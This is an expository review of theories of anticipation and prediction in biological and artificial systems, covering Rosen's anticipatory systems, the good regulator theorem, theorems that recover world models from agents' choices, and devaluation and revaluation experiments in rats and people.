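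The equation also describes a closed system, although Rosen's informal account includes information coming in from the world. Chrisley adds the system's inputs and its predictions of those inputs. Because inputs can depend on what the system does, it may also need to predict its own outputs. The pond controller's model leaves out the controller's outputs, which is why its forecast of 3.0 never comes true. A model that included four hours of pumping would have correctly forecast 4.2 at dusk.

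The system's predictions are also counted twice, since they are already part of its state. Separating them from the rest of the state solves this in many cases, but Chrisley keeps the general form because whatever physically carries a prediction can have other effects too. For example, a computer calculating a weather forecast also warms the room. A system that predicted itself completely would also need a model of its model of itself, and so on without end. Chrisley leaves this problem aside.

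These changes complicate the equation but do not undermine Rosen's idea. Chrisley's question about meaning is harder to deal with. Suppose a brain state makes an animal run from a predator. The state might mean that the predator will arrive in thirty seconds, or that the predator is now thirty seconds away. If the second description is always available, it is unclear what makes any state a prediction. Chrisley leaves open whether anything important depends on which description one chooses.

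Whether an animal predicts a predator's arrival or just responds to its distance seems to matter when the relation between present and future changes. Suppose the animal sees a flood slow the predator down. If it works out the arrival time from distance and speed, it can wait longer before running, although the predator is no farther away. An animal with a fixed response to distance will still run when the predator reaches the same distance as before.

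Chrisley also requires the equation to describe real causes inside the system, so a stone does not become anticipatory just because someone describes it that way. The restriction is useful, but it doesn't exclude the thermostat, because its switch does turn on the heating.

### Collier on autonomy

The pond controller protects fish because a fish farmer wants it to. In *Autonomy in Anticipatory Systems* (1999), the philosopher John Collier argues that artificial control systems get any meaning they have from their designers or owners. He similarly says that the functions of organs and parts of cells depend on the organism they belong to, and he sums up part of his view as "no function without autonomy".

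In *Conditions for Fully Autonomous Anticipation*, Collier seeks the minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for a system to anticipate autonomously. Under the definitions he uses, an anticipatory system must be able to adapt to external or internal conditions that do not exist yet, and an autonomous system must actively control the conditions of its own existence in ways that make it more viable. Parts of a system can also be partly autonomous and anticipate on their own, which usually makes the whole more efficient. But their functions can conflict with those of the whole. For example, a cell might prepare in ways that help it multiply at the body's expense.

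A system can meet both requirements without a model, as a bacterium could with fixed responses. The pond controller computes a forecast but does nothing to maintain itself. Autonomy may help explain why an outcome is good or bad for a system, but it is poor evidence of how the system prepares for that outcome.

Christensen and Hooker (2000) describe something closer to planning in *Anticipation in Autonomous Systems*. Their self-directed systems anticipate and evaluate the course of their own interactions, and change that course to reach goals that keep the system going. To show that an organism does this, an experimenter would have to show that its evaluation of how an interaction will go affects its behavior.

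### Criteria without a nervous system

*Biological Prescience* (Deans, 2021) proposes criteria that biologists can apply to organisms without brains. The causal criterion is that a process operates now to provide a function the organism is expected to need later. The ecological criteria concern whether evolution would favour such a process. One change must follow another reliably, the later change must affect survival or reproduction, and preparing for it must bring a net benefit.

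Deans's physiological criteria concern what triggers the response. A direct stimulus, such as a toxin, appears when the organism already needs to respond, whereas an indirect stimulus only tends to come before that need. For example, some plants detect chemicals released by damaged neighbours and start their defences before insects reach them. A mild dose of a stress can also prepare an organism for later exposure to it. Thale cress exposed to a bacterial infection accumulates inactive signalling proteins, which seem to help it respond faster the next time.

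At the biochemical level, Deans requires at least part of the preparation to begin before "error" appears, meaning a departure from the state the organism needs to maintain. Suppose a cell takes 40 minutes to make an enzyme. If it starts when the enzyme is first needed, it responds 40 minutes late, but starting half an hour earlier reduces the delay to 10 minutes.

These criteria are much easier to test than Rosen's definition, and they exclude the thermostat, which responds only after the room is too cold. But they concern the timing and usefulness of a response, and a fixed rule can satisfy them. Deans uses "anticipation" and "prediction" as synonyms, which makes it easy to overlook the difference between preparing early and computing a forecast.

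### The argument from structural coupling

Structural coupling is the biologist Humberto Maturana's term for how an organism and its surroundings change each other through repeated interaction until they fit together. Soto-Astorga and Letelier give the example of early bacteria that released oxygen into a world that had none. The oxygen poisoned many other organisms at first, but later lineages came to depend on it. Soto-Astorga and Letelier argue that this kind of history turns an organism into one of Rosen's anticipatory systems.

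On this account, an anticipatory system must meet four conditions. It must contain an incomplete model of something else. The model's present state must encode a future state of what it models. The system must use this prediction to act through effectors. The model must help preserve some property of the system. In an organism, on this account, the model is the network of molecules that carries signals and controls genes. The senses do the encoding, and the property preserved is the organization that makes the organism the kind of thing it is.

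Soto-Astorga and Letelier's main evidence that this network predicts anything is its speed. Signals inside a cell take milliseconds to seconds and changes in gene activity take minutes, while the relevant changes outside take minutes to hours or longer. But a process can be faster than another without running ahead of it. A thermostat's switch closes in a fraction of a second while the room cools over hours, yet the switch does not run through the room's later temperatures in advance. Soto-Astorga and Letelier acknowledge that a chain of causes is not enough, since even a falling rock's present state determines its later ones. They reply that an organism's network selects which chain of actions to start and has already run ahead of the environment. The difference in speed does not show that the network has run ahead, so they still need evidence for that claim.

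Their more original proposal concerns what makes a model correct. Rosen compared the predicted state with the state that actually followed. This works badly when the organism's actions help to determine what follows, as the pond controller's unfulfilled forecast illustrates. Soto-Astorga and Letelier replace the comparison with a loop:

*s*(*t* + *h*) = σ(μ(π(*s*(*t*)), *m*(*t*)))

Here *s* is what the organism senses, π selects an action, μ gives the effect of that action on the surroundings *m*, and σ turns the new surroundings into what the organism senses next. The organism is structurally coupled to its surroundings when this loop settles into stable, recurring patterns that fit the model and preserve the organism. If the organism no longer fits its surroundings, it can sometimes restore the fit by changing its regulatory networks, which an observer would call learning.

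However, a stable loop is not enough to show that a system anticipates. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18°C and off at 20°C helps produce the temperatures it senses next, and the thermostat and room settle into a regular cycle. Soto-Astorga and Letelier could reply that the thermostat does not maintain its own organization. But then this requirement, which resembles Collier's autonomy, is what excludes the thermostat.

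### Comparing the criteria

Applying these criteria to the same four cases gives the following results:

| Criterion | Thermostat | *E. coli* preparing for maltose | Tree shedding leaves by day length | Pond controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosen's definition, read loosely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rosen's definition, read strictly | No | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |
| Collier's autonomous anticipation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
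| Deans's criteria | No | Yes | Yes | Meets the timing criterion, but is not an organism |
| Soto-Astorga and Letelier's four conditions, as they apply them | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The "not shown" entries could change. The strict reading would begin to look plausible for a single cell if researchers found a molecule in *E. coli* whose level tracked the time left before maltose arrived, and if changing that level made the bacterium prepare earlier or later. They would still have to show that the level matched the bacterium's progress through the gut when passage was unusually fast or slow, because otherwise the molecule might only be a timer started by lactose.

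## Theorems that link good control to an internal model

Rosen's definition, applied strictly, requires looking inside a system for a model that runs ahead of events, which is hard to do in a cell or a brain. It would be easier to measure how well the system performs and infer the model from that. Several theorems seem to allow this, but how much they prove depends on their definitions of good performance and of a model.

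### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) considers a system in state *s*, a regulator that responds with *r*, and an outcome *z* that depends on *s* and *r*. In one of its examples, the system is a flying pheasant and a gun, the regulator is the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

They call regulation successful if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how spread out they are:

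*H* = −Σ *p*(*z*) × log₂ *p*(*z*)

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely. Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the simplest regulator that minimizes the entropy of the outcome always gives the same response to the same state. Its response is therefore a function of the state, *r* = *h*(*s*), which is what they mean by calling it a model.

For the proof, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. If A happens 60% of the time overall and B 40%, the entropy of the outcomes is 0.97 bits. Giving the first response more often could change the split to 70% and 30% and lower the entropy to 0.88 bits, so the original entropy was not the lowest possible. A best regulator's responses in any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome. Switching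 between those responses doesn't lower the entropy, so the simplest such regulator uses only one response in each state.

Conant and Ashby concluded that a successful regulator must make a model, and that a brain must therefore model its environment. But they acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models, and described these as unnecessarily complex.

The larger problem is that the theorem requires very little of a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator doing the same thing in every state also satisfies the theorem, because a constant function is still a function. A simple reflex satisfies it too. Conant and Ashby describe a cow that starts to produce more heat when icy air reaches its skin, before its blood has cooled. A fixed rule linking cold skin to more heat would count as a model in their sense,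 although the rule need not represent the cow's later temperature.

*From Maps to Metabolism* objects that the theorem shows only that a model is present, not that the model is causally active. The theorem does not show even that a model is present in any useful sense, because a constant response can meet its definition of a model.

### Adding memory and a choice of tasks

In 2021 the researcher John Wentworth published a repaired version of the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. He pointed out that in the original proof the regulator observes the system's state directly and never has to infer it, so a regulator that merely copied the state would count as modeling the system.

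A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* added that low entropy need not be good. If a city's streets tend to fill with garbage, a regulator that does nothing may produce the most predictable result. Wentworth replied that one can define the outcome so that lower entropy means a better result, but agreed that the original proof does not work with this definition.

In Wentworth's version, the regulator receives data, keeps a memory of it, and only later learns which decision it must make. It then acts on the memory and the later information. Suppose someone looks at the sky in the morning and leaves a note for a person who won't see it. In the afternoon, that person will have to decide either whether to take an umbrella or whether to hang out washing. The umbrella is worth taking if the chance of rain is above 50%, and the washing is worth hanging out if the chance is below 30%.

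| Morning sky | Chance of rain | Umbrella | Washing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20% | Leave | Hang out |
| Patchy cloud | 40% | Leave | Keep in |
| Thin, high cloud | 40% | Leave | Keep in |
| Dark cloud | 80% | Take | Keep in |

If the umbrella were the only possible decision, the note would need just two versions, "take" and "leave". Because the question may be about washing, the note must also distinguish a 20% chance from a 40% chance. The shortest sufficient note would not distinguish the two kinds of cloud that give a 40% chance.

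Wentworth's theorem generalises this. It assumes that the regulator makes the best possible decisions, that its memory holds no more information than it needs, and that the possible decisions are varied enough that whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities for the system's state, at least one later decision should differ. The memory must then differ whenever the probabilities differ, or the regulator would get that decision wrong. It must also be the same whenever the probabilities are the same, because any further distinction would be information the regulator doesn't need. The possible memories therefore correspond one to one with the possible sets of probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends an earlier step in this argument to outcomes that are partly random.

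This is a much better reason to call the memory a model, but the theorem does not determine what form the memory takes. The note could read "40%" or "leave the umbrella, keep the washing in". Both versions distinguish the same cases, but the second contains only decisions. If the umbrella broke and a heavier one were worth carrying only above an 85% chance of rain, someone with the percentage could work out whether to carry it, but someone with only the decisions could not.

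### The internal model principle

In 1976, Francis and Wonham published a stricter result in control engineering, for controllers that must completely remove the effect of a disturbance. *Business World Model* (2026) quotes their requirement that the feedback path contain a "suitably reduplicated model" of the disturbance's dynamics. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) likewise describes the model as a part of the controller that reproduces the dynamics outside it.

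Imagine a platform on a ship that rises and falls with a regular swell. A motor moves the platform the other way, and the controller can measure only the movement that remains. At one-second intervals, the swell displaces the platform by 0, 8, 8, 0, −8 and −8 centimetres, and then the pattern repeats. These are points on a sine wave with a six-second period, and they follow the rule

*d*(*t* + 1) = *d*(*t*) − *d*(*t* − 1)

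If the controller succeeds completely, the remaining movement is zero and the controller receives no signal. The motor must still go up and down with the swell. So the controller must produce a six-second oscillation with no input, which means it contains an oscillator with the same period as the swell.

Let *u* be the motor's correction and *e* = *d* − *u* the movement that remains. One controller that works is

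*u*(*t* + 1) = *u*(*t*) − *u*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*) − ½*e*(*t* − 1)

The terms in *u* copy the swell's rule, and the terms in *e* adjust the size and timing of the oscillation. Subtracting this equation from the swell's equation gives *e*(*t* + 1) = −½*e*(*t* − 1), so the error halves in size every two seconds.

| Second | Swell (cm) | Motor's correction (cm) | Remaining movement (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
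| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 4 | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| 5 | −8 | −10 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 | −1 |

A controller that has no oscillator and only corrects by half of the last error leaves about 76% of the movement, however long it runs.

Here the model is inside the controller. If the sensor failed and read zero once the platform was steady, the motor would keep matching the swell. Similarly, some followers in anticipating synchronization keep running ahead of a driver for a while after losing its signal. But the oscillator reproduces only the swell, not what would happen if the motor did something else, so the controller cannot use its forecast to compare actions.

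The requirement also depends on the task. If the platform only had to stay within a few centimetres of its proper height, other designs might be good enough. If a sensor measured the swell directly, the controller could copy each reading and would need no oscillator. For a constant disturbance, such as a steady draught in a house, the required model is a single remembered number, the running total of past errors kept by an integrator. Once the error is zero, the total stays constant and keeps the heater at the right level.

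### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues study a more flexible system, an agent that can pursue many goals in the same environment. They prove that if the agent does well enough on these goals, an investigator can use its choices alone to work out how the environment behaves.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent observes the current one. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. Its policy is deterministic and takes as input a goal and the history so far.

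A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 succeeds at least 40% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent achieves half the time.

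Suppose a robot is in a building with a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes. An investigator who does not know this figure offers the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Raise the left arm, then push the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times.
- Raise the right arm, then push the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

The robot has to answer by raising an arm before the first push. The investigator repeats the question with larger and larger values of *k* and records which arm the robot raises.

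| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right arm |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right arm |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left arm |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left arm |

A perfect robot switches to the left arm at *k* = 7. Dividing 7 by the ten pushes gives 0.7, the correct probability. The match is partly luck, because it would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.645 and 0.741. More pushes would narrow this range. Richens and colleagues' published procedure subtracts a half from *k* before dividing, which gives 0.65.

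The robot does not have to be perfect. At *k* = 7, raising the right arm would give it a 38% chance of success when 62% was available, which is about 38% below the best available chance. A robot with a failure rate lower than that must switch at *k* = 7.

For a true probability *p*, the general limit on the error is

|estimate − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten pushes correspond to a depth of 21, because each push takes two steps (reaching the door and pushing it, then getting the required result) and raising an arm adds one more. For a perfect robot and *p* = 0.7, the formula limits the error to 0.145. With 1,000 pushes, the limit falls to 0.014. Even for a robot with a 90% failure rate, the error would be at most 0.046 if that rate held for goals that long.

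Applying the procedure to every combination of state, action and next state produces a complete set of estimated probabilities. Richens and colleagues call this set a world model because it can be used to simulate the environment.

They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With agents trained on 500 random steps, the estimates were off by 0.157 on average for goals up to depth 50. With agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.034. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates.

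However, these agents already had an explicit model, which they learned from their training steps and used to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but not what the procedure would find in an agent that had learned its behaviour without building a model.

### Why one step ahead is not enough

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals, meaning that the agent must reach the desired state with its first action. Suppose a room has two buttons, and each opens the door with the same probability. Pressing either is a perfect policy whether that probability is 1% or 99%, so an observer can't infer the probability from the policy. If one button worked more often than the other, a perfect agent would only have to know which one, and would press the same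 button whether the chances were 20% and 10% or 90% and 80%.

The longer goals are different because they compare an action's probability of success with a number that the investigator chooses. An agent that knows only which button is better cannot tell whether to expect as many as seven openings in ten presses.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this to the weakness of the good regulator theorem. A constant policy can be enough for immediate control but fails once a task requires several coordinated steps.

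### Randomness, hidden states and uneven ability

In 2026, researchers relaxed the unrealistic requirement that an agent see everything, never act at random and do well on every goal.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. The limit is one half because the questions are either-or, and an agent that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would get at least half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the door.

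Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The investigator can ask the robot to choose between ten openings in a row and several failures in a row. If the door opens 70% of the time, the chance of ten openings is 2.8%, of two failures 9%, and of three failures 2.7%. A perfect robot would therefore choose two failures over ten openings, but ten openings over three failures. From these two choices, the investigator can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.70 and 0.75.

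The theorem still holds if the agent cannot see which state it is in, even when every state looks the same. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive but explains that the goals refer to the real states and set no time limit. An agent therefore needs to reason only about its first choice, and after getting that right it can wander at random until it has completed the ten trials. If the goals referred instead to what the agent observes, a perfect agent would not need to know the underlying world.

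In the original theorem, the investigator learns the probability from one decision the agent makes at the start. To make that decision, the agent needs information about how often the door opens. Although the theorem's goals have many steps, the agent does not need to plan a route through the building or foresee a particular sequence of events.

Nayebi replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average. If the better option in an either-or question has a 62% chance of success, an agent that chooses the worse one a fraction *w* of the time loses about 0.38 × *w* of its possible success. An average loss of 5% on such questions would mean choosing the worse option about 13% of the time. When the options are nearly equal, the agent can choose the worse one often and still lose little, so we learn less from those questions.

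Nayebi proves that agents that observe only part of their environment also need memory to perform well on average. Suppose a door looks the same whether or not someone locked it an hour ago. An agent that does well at predicting whether the door will open must remember, in some form, whether it was locked. But Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states if its goals never depend on the difference.

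Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent performs evenly enough across goals for the original theorem to apply. They consider agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is imperfect, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is a deep enough goal on which it does worse than that. So for these agents, one cannot hold the failure rate fixed and make the goals deeper until the error disappears.

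Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time. In their version, the robot chooses between exactly *r* openings and exactly *r* + 1. With ten pushes and *p* = 0.7, a perfect robot first prefers the smaller number at *r* = 7, since the chance of exactly seven openings is 26.7% and the chance of exactly eight is 23.3%. The estimate of *p* is (7 + ½)/11, or about 0.68, and its error is guaranteed to be at most 0.045. For transitions that an agent does not handle well, any model that fits its behaviour may differ from the real environment.

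Their procedure can certify a transition only if the investigator already knows its true probability, because it checks whether that probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. It can therefore confirm that an agent's behaviour fits a known environment, but it cannot certify what the agent reveals about an unknown one.

A system built for one purpose reveals much less about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) studies agents that maximize a single fixed reward. In an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, there are *m*ⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. If all such environments are assumed equally likely at the start, each policy is the best one in an equal share of them, so learning which policy is best provides exactly *n* × log₂ *m* bits of information about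 the environment.

With ten states and two actions, specifying a controller's policy takes 10 bits, one yes-or-no choice per state, but describing the environment takes 180 separate probabilities. A perfect controller with one goal can therefore leave most of its environment undetermined, so good performance at a single task, such as preparing for maltose, is weak evidence of a detailed model.

### A model that the observer supplies

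In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that every good regulator has a model, but they change the definition of having one. Their definition requires that an observer be able to interpret the regulator's states as beliefs that change consistently with what the regulator does and senses.

For example, a thermostat may have to keep a room between 18 and 21°C. The room warms by 1°C a minute when the heater is on and cools by 1°C a minute when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off when the thermometer reaches 21°C and back on when it reaches 18°C. In normal operation, the room is at 18, 19 or 20°C when the heater is on, and at 19, 20 or 21°C when it is off.

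An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is at 18, 19 or 20°C. A minute of heating should bring it to 19, 20 or 21°C. If the thermometer then reads 21°C, the heater goes off, and the belief attached to "off" includes 21°C. Otherwise, the heater stays on and the room must be at 19 or 20°C, both of which the belief attached to "on" includes. That belief is less precise than it could be, because it still includes 18°C, but Virgo and colleagues allow a regulator to forget information.

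The general proof works in the same way. Let *R* be a set of combinations of regulator state *x* and environment state *y*. *R* must contain at least one combination, all of them must be acceptable, and each must lead to another combination in *R*. If such a set exists, the regulator can keep things acceptable indefinitely. The observer then defines the belief attached to *x* as

ψ(*x*) = all the states *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in *R*

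Every state in *R* leads to another state in *R*, so any environment state that the present belief allows turns into one that the next belief allows. The beliefs are therefore consistent, and they always imply that the situation is acceptable. The argument also works in reverse, so good regulation is equivalent to having an interpretation of this kind.

The theorem needs very few assumptions, but it covers objects that plainly do not model anything. Virgo and colleagues' example is a doorstop. It has only one state, so an observer can attribute to it a permanent belief that the door is in an acceptable position. They call this a trivial model and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose state changes in complicated ways as clues rule out suspects. They conclude that their theorem gives no reason to start designing a regulator by building a model.

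The thermostat lies between these cases. Its two states carry information about the temperature, but the rule that heating adds 1°C a minute is part of the observer's description. The theorem explains well when a system can be described as having beliefs, so it cannot also test whether the system contains a predictive model.

### Implied and consulted models

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites Richens and colleagues for a proof that an agent able to generalise across enough tasks must have learned a world model. That summary is fair if "world model" means information that someone could recover from the agent's policy, but misleading if it means a component that the agent runs to predict what its actions will do. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

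No theorem that relies only on a policy could show this. A table of recorded decisions could replace the robot's planner, just as one could replace the heating simulator. The procedure for recovering probabilities uses only choices, so it would give the same answers for the table as for the planner that filled it in. The table also need not be the result of learning, since an engineer could have installed it complete.

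One might reply that such a table would be impossibly large. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a table covering every two-option goal of depth ten would need more than 2²⁰⁰⁰ entries. Any physical system that handled all these goals would have to use something more compact, and a stored set of probabilities is an obvious candidate. This argument is reasonable for systems that cope with a huge variety of new goals. Like Wentworth's theorem, it adds a memory limit to the requirement for good performance.

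But the proof needs far fewer goals. The same environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With ten trials for each, a table of about 20,000 first moves would cover every goal the investigator tests, and another 400 entries could tell the agent how to get back to each state. A small computer could hold this table. An investigator who tested only those goals would recover a world model from it, although the table would be useless for almost any other goal.

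A compact system could also store a threshold, which falls between a table and a probability. Suppose the robot stores the number 7 and raises its left arm whenever *k* is at least 7. That threshold is correct for ten pushes, but for twenty it should be 14. A robot that stored the probability 0.7 and calculated the odds could answer correctly in both cases. If someone oiled the hinges so that the door opened 90% of the time, changing 0.7 to 0.9 would correct the robot's answers for any number of pushes.

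To show that the robot uses the 0.7, an investigator would have to change the number inside the robot and see whether its choices change to match. Richens and colleagues warn that using such interventions to establish a world model risks circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly already assumes that it has a causal model. That risk is real if the investigator assumes that the agent will adapt, but an experiment can test whether it does. If changing 0.7 to 0.9 moved the switching point from 7 to 9 for ten pushes and from 14 to 18 for twenty, the robot would be using the number as a probability. If nothing changed, the robot would not be using the number to make these choices.

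## Behavioural tests for foresight

An engineer can change one number inside a robot and see whether its choices change, but this is much harder to do in a rat, so psychologists usually change something outside the animal, such as how good a food is. In a revaluation test, they change the value of an outcome, or the route to it, outside the setting where the animal normally works for it. They then return the animal to that setting and see whether its choices change before it can learn from the new results.

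The test distinguishes model-based choice from choice based on cached values. In model-based choice, an animal works out what an action would lead to and how good that outcome is now. A cached value is a stored score for an action that comes from past reward and does not record which outcome the action leads to. If the outcome becomes less valuable, an animal that relies on cached values keeps acting as before until new experience lowers the score. Psychologists call this behaviour habit.

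### Spoiling the reward

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first experiment of this kind, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. For one group, the experimenters then paired the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats ate fewer of them. A second group got the same pellets and the same illness, but at separate times. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered pellets. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others.

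Withholding the pellets is essential, because a rat that got a nasty pellet for pressing could learn to stop. Both groups had the same history with the lever, and pressing it had only produced something good, so their cached values for pressing should have been equal. The rats that pressed less seem to have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad.

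*Anticipations Control Behavior* (Butz and Hoffmann, 2002) describes a 1985 experiment by Colwill and Rescorla in which rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After the experimenters had paired one of the foods with nausea, the rats preferred the action that had produced the other food. This preference makes it unlikely that the illness had just put the rats off the whole apparatus.

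In the second experiment, from 1990, the lever gave pellets and the chain gave sucrose while a noise was on, and the reverse while a light was on. After the experimenters devalued the sucrose, the rats preferred the lever during the noise and the chain during the light. All four combinations of signal and action had been rewarded equally in training, so rats relying on stored scores would have had no preference. The rats needed to know which food each action produced under each signal.

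Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give two criteria for calling an action goal-directed. The action must reflect knowledge of its outcome, and the animal must want that outcome at the time. Devaluation tests both criteria together. Another test makes food equally available whether or not the animal presses a lever, and a goal-directed animal should then press less.

Rats respond to devaluation after moderate training, but Adams found that after long training they kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Dolan and Dayan report that Tricomi and colleagues found the same pattern in people when they compared a briefly trained group with an extensively trained one.

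Dickinson argued in 1985 that extended training produces habits indirectly. A well-practised rat presses a lever so steadily that it no longer experiences how pressing more or less changes its reward. Some reward schedules weaken the relationship between pressing and reward from the start. If a pellet becomes available about once a minute, a rat that presses 30 times a minute earns hardly more than one that presses 10 times. Consistent with this idea, Dickinson reported that such schedules produce habits even after little training. In *A theory of actions and habits*, Pérez and Dickinson propose that a goal-directed system follows the correlation between pressing and reward, while a habit system responds to rewards that come soon after the action, and that the strengths of the two add together.

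Habits may form less reliably than textbook accounts suggest. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that many experiments found no habit even after extensive training.

### Learning a maze before there is food in it

Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth after an animal has learned how to get it. Edward Tolman, who thought rats learn something like a map of their surroundings, had earlier done roughly the opposite by letting rats learn a maze that contained nothing they wanted and then adding food.

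*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes these experiments. Without food, the rats did not clearly improve at avoiding dead ends. When food appeared at the end of the maze, between 3 and 11 days later, they did significantly better than rats that had found food there from their first day in the maze. Psychologists call this latent learning because what the rats had learned did not show until they had a use for it.

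The simplest kind of cached learning is slow to learn a long route. Suppose a maze has 14 junctions and each run passes information about reward back by one junction. The first food raises only the score for the last correct turn, and the score for the first turn does not change until the fourteenth rewarded run. A rat that already knows how the junctions connect could work out the route back from the food after finding it once.

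However, being taken out of a maze might itself be mildly rewarding, and in many of these experiments rats on unrewarded runs were taken out when they reached the place where food would later be. Menezes and colleagues report that Karn and Munn compared such rats with others that explored for the same length of time but were taken out from anywhere in the maze. Both groups later learned faster than rats that had not explored, but the rats taken out at the future food location did better. So the place where a run ended mattered, but it cannot explain all of the benefit.

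A rat could also show latent learning without working through the maze one junction at a time. It could store how often it tends to reach each place after leaving each other place, and look up which turns usually lead to the food. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a successor representation. Menezes and colleagues simulated agents that learned one, with 50 unrewarded runs before 50 rewarded ones. These agents reached the goal sooner than agents that had not explored, and exploration helped most when the earlier runs had ended where the reward would later be. Part of this advantage may come from the extra practice the simulation gave these agents at associating the goal with itself, to imitate the time that real rats spend shut in the goal box.

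### Swapping the rewards or the links

A small example separates all three methods. A subject starts in state 1 or state 2, and each start leads through a middle state to a reward:

1 → 3 → 5, worth 10

2 → 4 → 6, worth 1

After enough practice, every method favours state 1, but each for a different reason.

With cached values, the subject stores *V*(1) = 10 and *V*(2) = 1. It learned the first number by repeatedly moving from state 1 to state 3 and adjusting:

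*V*(1) ← *V*(1) + α × [*V*(3) − *V*(1)]

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The adjustment happens only when the subject actually makes that move.

With a successor representation, the subject stores *M*(*s*, *s*′), the number of times it expects to visit *s*′ after starting in *s*. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the general formula, in which later visits count for less, but that makes no difference in this example. The subject also stores the reward in each state, *R*, and multiplies the two when it has to choose:

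*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) × *R*(*s*′)

Starting in state 1, it expects to visit state 5 once and state 6 never, so *V*(1) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10.

With model-based choice, the subject stores only single steps (1 leads to 3, and 3 leads to 5) and the rewards. It works out the path from each start when it has to choose.

Now the experimenter swaps the rewards, so that state 5 is worth 1 and state 6 is worth 10. The subject learns this by starting several times in states 3 and 4, without returning to state 1 or 2. If it relies on cached values, those for states 3 and 4 change, but those for 1 and 2 cannot, because they update only when the subject moves on from those states. It therefore still chooses state 1. If it uses a successor representation, it still correctly predicts that state 1 leads to state 5. Multiplying by the new rewards gives *V*(1) = 1 and *V*(2) = 10, so it switches to state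 2. A subject that works through the steps also switches.

Suppose the experimenter instead leaves the rewards alone and swaps the middle links, so that 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. The subject again learns the change from states 3 and 4 only. The successor representation now has the right entries for states 3 and 4, but its entry for state 1 still predicts a visit to state 5. A subject that relies on it therefore computes *V*(1) = 10 and wrongly stays with state 1. Only a subject that puts the steps together when it chooses will find that 1 → 3 → 6 is worth 1 and 2 → 4 → 5 is worth 10.

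| Change | Best start | Cached values | Successor representation | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewards swapped | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle links swapped | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes that researchers traditionally took success after either change as a sign of model-based learning. But the reward swap cannot distinguish model-based choice from choice based on a successor representation. Devaluing a rat's food or adding food to a maze it has explored cannot distinguish them either.

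### How people choose

Fifty-eight people played twenty games with this structure, with pictures of faces, scenes and objects as the states. Eight games swapped the rewards, eight swapped the links and four changed nothing. At the end of each game, the players rated which starting picture led to more reward.

Players' ratings moved furthest towards the newly better start after a reward swap. They moved less after a link swap (*p* < 0.01), but still much more than when nothing had changed. Players also took longer to answer after a link swap. None of the three methods alone predicts this pattern of ratings. Cached values would leave the ratings unchanged after either swap, model-based choice would change them equally after both, and a successor representation would change them only after a reward swap. A weighted mixture of model-based choice and a successor representation fits the ratings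 well.

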